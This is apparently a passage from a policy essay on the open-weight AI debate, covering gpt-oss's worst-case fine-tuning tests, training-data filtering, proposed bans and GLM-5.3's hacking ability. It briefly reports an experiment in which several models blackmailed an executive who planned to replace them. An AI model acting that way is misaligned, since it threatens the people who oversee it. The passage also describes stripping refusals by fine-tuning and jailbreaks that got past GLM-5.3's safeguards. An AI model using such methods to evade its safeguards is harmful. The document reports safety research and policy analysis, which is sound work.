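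That has since happened to at least one company, though not because of the government. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reports that Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Mowshowitz could cite this as a reason not to encourage open models, but the White House could cite it as a reason to want better American ones.

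Mowshowitz also doubted that open models could reliably be "founded on American values", since anyone can modify them after release. He is right about people who set out to change a model, but many businesses will use one largely unchanged, so the original developer's influence still matters. For example, CAISI found Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's models.

Anthropic praised the plan without mentioning open weights. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomes the work on interpretability and CAISI's evaluations, and asks for mandatory transparency about safety testing and stricter chip controls. It also welcomes the continuation of NAIRR, which is part of the open-weight section, but does not mention that section's purpose. In IAPS's collection of staff reactions, researchers praised the security measures, wanted more transparency from American developers, and suggested that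 the United States and China might need to agree on ways to keep powerful AI under human control. They did not discuss the section on open models either, and none of Bullock's ten highlights is about it.

In March, the Future of Life Institute had asked for export controls without an open-source exception. The White House instead promised developers a free choice about releasing their weights. MIRI had wanted coordination with China, but the plan's stated aim was American dominance.

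### What silence can and cannot show

Anthropic and IAPS praised the plan but did not address its section on open weights, which was one of the more prominent. Their responses don't establish support for open weights or opposition to them. Anthropic had asked in March for limits on certain weights, and its July response did not withdraw that request. IAPS took no position on open weights before or after the plan.

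Silence on open weights in the March comments is slightly more informative, because the White House had named open-source development as a topic. A group that thought publishing weights was the most urgent danger in AI would probably have raised it. But each group had to choose what to emphasize. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) said it was highlighting the policies it considered most urgent. An omission from such a list shows that the group gave the issue lower priority, but it is weak evidence of the group's position on it. The 2024 comments are a better record of what these groups believed because NTIA had asked only about open weights.

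Safety groups also had tactical reasons to keep quiet. In early 2025 they had reason to fear that the administration would close the AI Safety Institute, and a group trying to save it might not have wanted a dispute over open models. Anthropic had more reason than most to keep quiet because it was selling a closed model. Silence after July may have a simpler explanation. The Center for AI Safety read the plan's actions as mostly help for academics, which would leave little to oppose.

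### What happened to the actions

The plan was a policy document with no legal force of its own, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models the government buys. None was mainly about open weights. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security measures would get orders too, and warned that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to choose which parts of the plan to carry out.

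CAISI has done some of the work the plan assigned to it. The plan directed it to study Chinese models, including their agreement with Communist Party talking points, and it reported on DeepSeek's models two months later. In 2026 it also assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These evaluations provide more information about foreign open models than about American ones.

Of the five actions in the open-weight section, the research and development plan is the easiest to check, because it should end in a published document. The government had collected comments on it by the end of May 2025, before the Action Plan came out. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* still describes the plan as forthcoming, but this is weak evidence that it is unpublished, since the page may be out of date. The other actions are harder to check. NAIRR already existed as a pilot, a market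 in computing power depends on private companies, and NTIA could count a single meeting as bringing people together.

The plan promised to let developers decide whether to release model weights. By August 2026, however, the government and American technology companies were debating whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

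## August 2025: OpenAI's gpt-oss and its reception

On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the White House endorsed open models, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could, to see how much harm an attacker might do. GovAI had recommended this kind of test in 2023. Several people who usually criticize open releases thought OpenAI had handled this one well, though some of them still wished it had kept the weights private.

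The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b does nearly as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was then selling. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models, without the exclusions in Llama 2's licence. OpenAI kept the training data private, so neither model is open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

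### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

Soon after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users in a Reddit question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In March he promised an open model, which OpenAI had planned to release in July, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025). When it was released, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values", which is almost exactly the White House's argument. OpenAI also mentioned businesses that want to run AI on their own machines, and organizations and countries that cannot afford closed models.

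The release probably did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who pointed out that OpenAI built the models only from publicly known components, so competitors would learn nothing about the design of its best models. Goldman called the release a strategic response to open competitors. OpenAI nevertheless declined to publish comparisons with Chinese models on general ability at launch. Its safety researchers did compare gpt-oss with Chinese models, because their case for releasing it depended partly on the result.

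### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. That rate is a poor measure of risk when users can remove the refusals, as Lermen and colleagues had shown. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tested altered versions of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with expertise, specialist data and perhaps a few million dollars for computing, but not enough to train an equally good model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training tools, they made one version that no longer refused and two that also had extra training, one in biology and one in hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of the altered models.

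The researchers wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They also wanted to know whether it would be much more dangerous than the open models already available. For the first question, they compared it with OpenAI's o3, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

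Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model lost no measurable ability. The extra biology training then raised its scores on many tests, with these results:

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
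| Finding mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly better |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | No better | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |

The expert scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI calculated them in different ways. The 36.4 percent, for example, is the 80th percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates.

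The altered model's hacking ability was less worrying. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and by three points on professional-level security puzzles. Neither it nor any other model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without help. Most of its failures had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long things would take or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75 percent success rate on the professional puzzles. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be detected. These results describe the models of mid-2025. By 2026, AISI was measuring how far open models could get through long simulated attacks.

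OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. It was less clear how much publishing the model would add to the abilities of open models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four of its own tests and found that the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better on average than R1-0528 with web browsing. After SecureBio finished its analysis, but while OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI found that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss and concluded that publishing its model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for publishing the same weights before those releases.

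The comparison also probably overstated the altered gpt-oss's lead over other open models. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but did no such training on the others, and it acknowledged that it was underestimating what an attacker could get out of them.

### What the outside reviewers could and could not do

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticize its method: SecureBio; METR, which evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. The changes included adding training data about faulty lab procedures and building the test of unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have seen online.

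It declined three urgent recommendations and explained why:

- One was to let the model make several attempts in every test and use the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little more from repeating it in all of them.
- Another was to stop using the test of published procedures to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
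- The last was to measure how well an open model could fill in wherever a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the result would show little about truly malicious requests.

The last reply is fair but incomplete. The recommendation came closest to what governments had been trying to find out, which was what open weights add for someone who already has a closed model. OpenAI's tests could not answer this because they used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones.

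METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI to set out clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning ones fixed in advance, but did not share them.

o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of the four main biology tests OpenAI used at the time, missing it only on the one covering published lab procedures. Whether a model counted as High might therefore depend heavily on one test, and outsiders could not check how OpenAI weighed it.

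Outside experts, including METR, improved the test but had no say in the decision to release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the release was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR said its conclusions did not change.

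### Praise, and doubts about the moving bar

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company with fine-tuning the model as part of its testing, getting useful outside advice, and disclosing which advice it had rejected. David Manheim, who said he was no fan of open-sourcing frontier models, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have done this one "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar". Adler also complained that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, then failed to carry them out and quietly dropped the promise. He said the closed models that hundreds of millions of people used were getting less of this testing than gpt-oss.

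Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* collected these reactions. He called OpenAI's two questions the right rule for anyone determined to publish, provided that a bad answer to either would have stopped the release. He thought the second question was the weaker safeguard. In his view, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and better model and released it because it was not *too much* better than what was already available, and the next developer could do the same.

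Critics of marginal risk had already objected that its baseline shifts, and gpt-oss gave them a concrete example. OpenAI had judged how dangerous the model could be by comparing it with two Chinese models that were only weeks old. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this approach rested on "a moving target" and on the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. Outsiders had reviewed the method but could not have stopped the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Users soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its safeguards removed.

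Wallace and colleagues had given the same warning, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any one of them being a big step. OpenAI's first question sets a limit that does not change when a rival releases a model. But the limit only works if developers keep it when a popular model reaches it, and only OpenAI knew exactly where it was.

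### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, tentatively supported the release. He still guessed, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, that it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, an average over many possible futures, most of them with no attack. His estimate would have been higher if other developers had been at least as careful as OpenAI, because there would have been fewer similar models to download.

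Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that people would conclude in hindsight that gpt-oss-120b had met the High threshold after all, and a 35 percent chance for o3. OpenAI had used o3 as its example of a model safely below High, so he was disputing its point of comparison. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much better at biology than other open models. But he thought that preventing a race to the bottom required asking how dangerous models of this general ability were, and that OpenAI's tests did not rule out that they met the High threshold.

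He supported the release anyway because he was most worried about loss of control, which might kill nearly everyone. He had argued two months earlier, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, that open weights speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI, and that both could reduce this larger risk. Against these benefits, he estimated that releasing models able to significantly help amateurs with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation.

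This argument relies heavily on the larger risk. With 8 billion people alive, a release expected to cause 2,000 deaths would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in four million. Helping safety researchers could plausibly do that, but helping rival AI developers could just as plausibly raise the chance by the same amount, and nobody can measure an effect that small. MIRI shared the worry about loss of control but reached the opposite conclusion about publishing capable models.

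Mowshowitz's main objection was that he expected Chinese companies to build on gpt-oss and train their own models on its answers, especially because it writes out its reasoning in full. He thought this would narrow the American lead, and that people would then cite the narrower lead as proof that export controls had failed. He called the release "a huge mistake" even setting aside direct misuse. OpenAI had left the reasoning visible for safety reasons. It had deliberately not trained the models to make their reasoning look good, so that researchers, possibly including Redwood's, could study whether reading it helps to catch misbehaviour.

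### Whether the tests missed something, or the models were too weak to matter

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they had. Their training data was fairly small, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had also imagined an attacker working alone from the original weights. METR pointed to another possibility, outside the scope of its review, that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from that much more capable version.

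In a reply to Greenblatt, a commenter with laboratory experience doubted that the biology tests could show much about whether the models were dangerous. Growing a virus takes skills that are hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample, and a written test captures only part of them. The 2026 laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit for novices, suggests that the commenter was right about the models of mid-2025. If so, OpenAI's tests made the models look more dangerous than they were.

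Another commenter went further, saying the models posed "next to zero risk" because they weren't very capable. Many early users agreed that gpt-oss knew very little outside science and programming. On OpenAI's own test of short factual questions, without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 91 percent. However, the larger model did only slightly worse than OpenAI's paid model o4-mini, which was wrong 75 percent of the time.

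Guive (2025), in *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, tried to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude 4 had blackmailed the executive, and Grok 4, Kimi K2 and a Qwen model responded similarly. More than half the time, gpt-oss lost track of which character it was playing and carried on writing other people's emails. It also could not tell what the test was designed to elicit, even when asked directly. A model this confused would make a poor attacker, but also a poor subject for the loss-of-control research that Greenblatt hoped it would help.

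Greenblatt accepted that the model might be much weaker than its benchmark scores implied. Part of the bad impression came from services that ran the models badly. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5 percent through one group of providers and 40.2 percent through another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

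### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

In the same month as gpt-oss, EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published a safeguard that both sides of the dispute could support. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning can make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. Bengio and colleagues were describing this research when they reported a tenfold improvement over defences added later.

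The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the data. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 91 percent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest, which was about 8 percent of the main set and 9 percent of a smaller, more specialized set used at the end of training. In a less strict version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the specialized set and the researchers kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

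The filtered models scored barely above chance on multiple-choice questions related to biological threats, with no loss of general ability. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about the subject over 10,000 steps. The models recovered some of the knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Independent testers had usually undone earlier defences within a few hundred steps.

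The researchers described several limits to their results. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting it to a search tool. Another defence helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also tiny by 2025 standards, and the test questions covered harmless knowledge related to threats. A reader on LessWrong added that a cleverer model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology.

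OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. It had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. This is probably because a model can still learn most of what is in a large body of text from half of it, but that is hard to confirm because OpenAI did not say how much it removed or how. O'Brien (2026) noted that Anthropic had since got positive results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* with a different method, which made OpenAI's result harder to explain.

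By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought the 2025 paper had been too optimistic. It had argued that supplying a model with documents gave an attacker little, since the attacker could read them without the model. That was reasonable for chatbots, but a year later O'Brien, who can program well, was getting tremendous help from many AI agents running experiments around the clock. An agent that has never learned a dangerous subject but can read about it and act on what it reads might likewise help an attacker a great deal. O'Brien also worried that open developers were treating filtering as a complete solution, and cited Moonshot as an example. Moonshot said it had used filtering to limit a Kimi model's hacking ability, but O'Brien found the company's own test results weak. Another commenter was not aware of many developers who talked about filtering at all.

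### Problems that both camps listed together

*Open Technical Problems* is unusual for who wrote it. Elizabeth Seger had led GovAI's 2023 paper on keeping some weights private, and Rishi Bommasani had helped write the Stanford and Princeton paper that criticized it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was another co-author, as were Bengio, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and several AISI researchers. They did not settle when developers should publish weights. They listed 16 unsolved technical problems, which fall into five groups:

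| Safeguard | What it might do | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Keep a model ignorant of dangerous subjects | Whether it works for hacking, where attack and defence need the same knowledge |
| Training methods | Make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive | Most methods fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or damage the model |
| Tests of altered models | Show what attackers could do before release | Nobody has agreed on which alterations to test |
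| Release in stages | Let developers watch for misuse first, for instance by keeping part of a model on their own servers | Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part |
| Tracing copies | Show where an altered model came from | Marks that are easy to hide are often easy to remove |

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the best a developer can do is make that burdensome. Even 10,000 steps of training might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part may be finding suitable data, though nobody knows how hard that is. When they wrote, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model they knew of whose developer had reported attacking it with this kind of fine-tuning before release.

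In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. Casper also said that open weights spread power and make much safety research possible, and that both may be necessary for a good future with AI. This position differs from EleutherAI's in 2021 mainly in treating safeguards for open models as an urgent research subject, and by 2025 EleutherAI was researching such safeguards itself.

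A year later, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a safety organization, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that developers respond to warning signs at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because they cannot fix an open model's safeguards after release. Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrowed thresholds from an earlier framework for AI in general and suggested ways to adjust them. They left out loss of control because, they said, there was no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

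## 2026: proposed bans, an industry letter and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI had defended publishing gpt-oss partly by pointing to Chinese open models that were about as good. A year later most of the strongest open models were Chinese, and officials in Washington were discussing whether Americans should be allowed to use them.

The Commerce Department had already tried export controls on a closed model. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreigner, inside the United States or abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Johns Hopkins center and the Future of Life Institute had proposed using export controls on dangerous open models. The order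 to Anthropic took effect only because one company could turn the models off, so open models are harder to control this way.

### Talk of a ban

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, at first without the weights. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models, according to Just Security. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models.

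Officials had considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models in 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the department granted a licence, or used its powers over supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Security agencies considered an advisory to discourage use. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these ideas, but some of those officials had since left.

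All of these measures were about who in the United States could use a model. None would have stopped Moonshot from publishing weights or a criminal from downloading them, the issues safety groups had been arguing about since 2023.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, the companies or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, denied taking part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By then the White House's public complaints were about distillation. It accused Chinese developers of secretly training on American models' answers on an industrial scale.

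Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China's government was apparently also considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had hoped that both governments would see a shared interest in not publishing the most dangerous models, but each was now mostly considering controls for its own reasons.

In early August the American restrictions were still under negotiation, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

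### The letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla among the original signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

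Most of the letter is about the economy. The signatories argued that open models let startups, hospitals and universities use AI without paying for a frontier model every time, and let customers keep control of their data. They asked for more computing power for researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and they asked for no "premature restrictions". They did not mention China, although a Chinese model had prompted the letter.

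On safety, they conceded that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also repeated EleutherAI and Mozilla's 2023 claim that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. Like Mozilla's 2023 statement, the letter does not identify any level of ability at which a developer should keep weights private.

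OpenAI's signature was consistent with what it told NTIA in 2024, when it supported both open and closed releases. At the time, it also wanted developers to test the most expensive models for catastrophic risks, a condition the letter does not include.

### Amodei's two scenarios

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, calling open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He then described two nightmare scenarios.

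His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the secret police.

He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would be badly misaligned. He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones here, since developers can't monitor them or take them back. But a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

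This is a good argument against the ban officials were considering, but it leaves out that honest businesses can also suffer from using an insecure model, as CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models had shown in 2025. That risk might justify rules for a bank's software, even if it does not justify banning a whole category of models.

Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, as he had in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He also proposed action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thought China might agree to them because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

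Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He expected the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. His view remains a forecast, since the 2026 laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit. He wanted rigorous testing to settle the question.

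Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. A company with a closed model can add filters and try again, but users can remove most safeguards from an open model, so failing might mean its developer can never publish the weights. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) argued that Anthropic was in effect advocating a ban. This is right about models that fail, but wrong about open weights as a category, because Amodei favoured exempting less capable models entirely. Whether the proposal would work like a ban in practice depends on how many open models would fail, which nobody knew in July.

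Anthropic's record fits that narrower reading. In 2025 it requested export restrictions on some weights, which stopped short of calling for a ban on open models but left open the possibility of restricting some of them.

Mowshowitz, who had partly welcomed the White House's endorsement of open models in 2025, was more critical of the letter. His newsletter issue *AI #179 Part 2* has a section titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Others proposed compromises. Just Security published a proposal to allow any model, including Chinese open ones, into the American market if it passed safety assessments. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argued that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because it would otherwise leave the field to China.

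### GLM-5.3

In mid-August Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known software flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

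A researcher at the safety consultancy Concordia AI believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). GovAI had recommended staged release in 2023. The delay gave defenders two weeks but no lasting control, because Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed companies controlling them.

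On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter, Brockman warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 had made both sides of the debate more credible.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release in April. Anthropic's selected partners had since found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that both models were strong at building complete attacks on software by themselves. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly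 increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic sells a competing product, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

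The 64 to 100 percent figure matters less than it seems, because a competent attacker with the weights can remove the refusals anyway. Weak refusals mainly help people who lack the skill or patience to alter the model.

### What the autumn attacks show about marginal risk

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open in April, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He saw the GLM-5.3 release as a test that could prove warnings about open weights wrong.

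A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

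Part of his complaint was about exaggeration, and he quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminals' hands. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". A few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence against either claim, though it counts more against Wiblin's.

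Reported hacks had also increased by late October. Lambert mentioned an incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he noted that the industry had a long history of hacks. None of this shows which models the attackers used. Defenders may also have found many of the software flaws by looking for them, as Anthropic's partners had done with a closed model.

Even a count of attacks that used open models would not measure how many attacks happened because the weights were published. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's serious break-ins rise from 100 to 160 a month, and investigators trace 40 of the extra 60 to attackers using open models. If 30 of those attackers would otherwise have bought stolen access to a closed model, and 5 would have succeeded with an older open one, publishing the new model's weights added 5 break-ins. If none of them had an alternative, it added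 all 40. A rise in reported hacks is consistent with either case.

Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals running a published model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. No company can notice the pattern and close the account, as it could with stolen access. This suggests that the marginal risk of open models will grow as closed companies get better at catching misuse, even if open models do not improve.

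Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse a hack by OpenAI's agents in July because its questions set off closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. None of this is much evidence about biology, where people can't patch themselves against a new virus.

### Views that crossed the old lines

The same article quoted Elizabeth Seger, lead author of GovAI's 2023 paper on keeping some weights private. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Her remark is consistent with the 2023 paper, which called publishing weights valuable in most cases. She did not claim that this argument outweighs the danger from every model.

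MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute did not sign the July letter. This is unsurprising given what they had asked governments to do in earlier years, but it does not mean they supported a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post from November, saw the companies at the frontier as the more urgent danger. The author, who works at a company that serves open models, wanted governments to stop frontier AI development because AI that improves itself might become impossible to contain. No ban on open weights would be needed. Today's open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. The leading companies' internal models are far ahead, and the author thought the gap was probably widening.

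MIRI's researchers had also wanted a halt, but they thought published models would make one harder, because more people could then work at the frontier. Both views could be right at different times. A halt could begin without a rule on open weights, but to last it would have to bind the developers who publish them. If governments stopped only the leading companies, open developers a few months behind would catch up within those months, and everyone could then download models as capable as the ones the companies had stopped at. Another post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, argues for this reason that open models may be much riskier in a slowdown.
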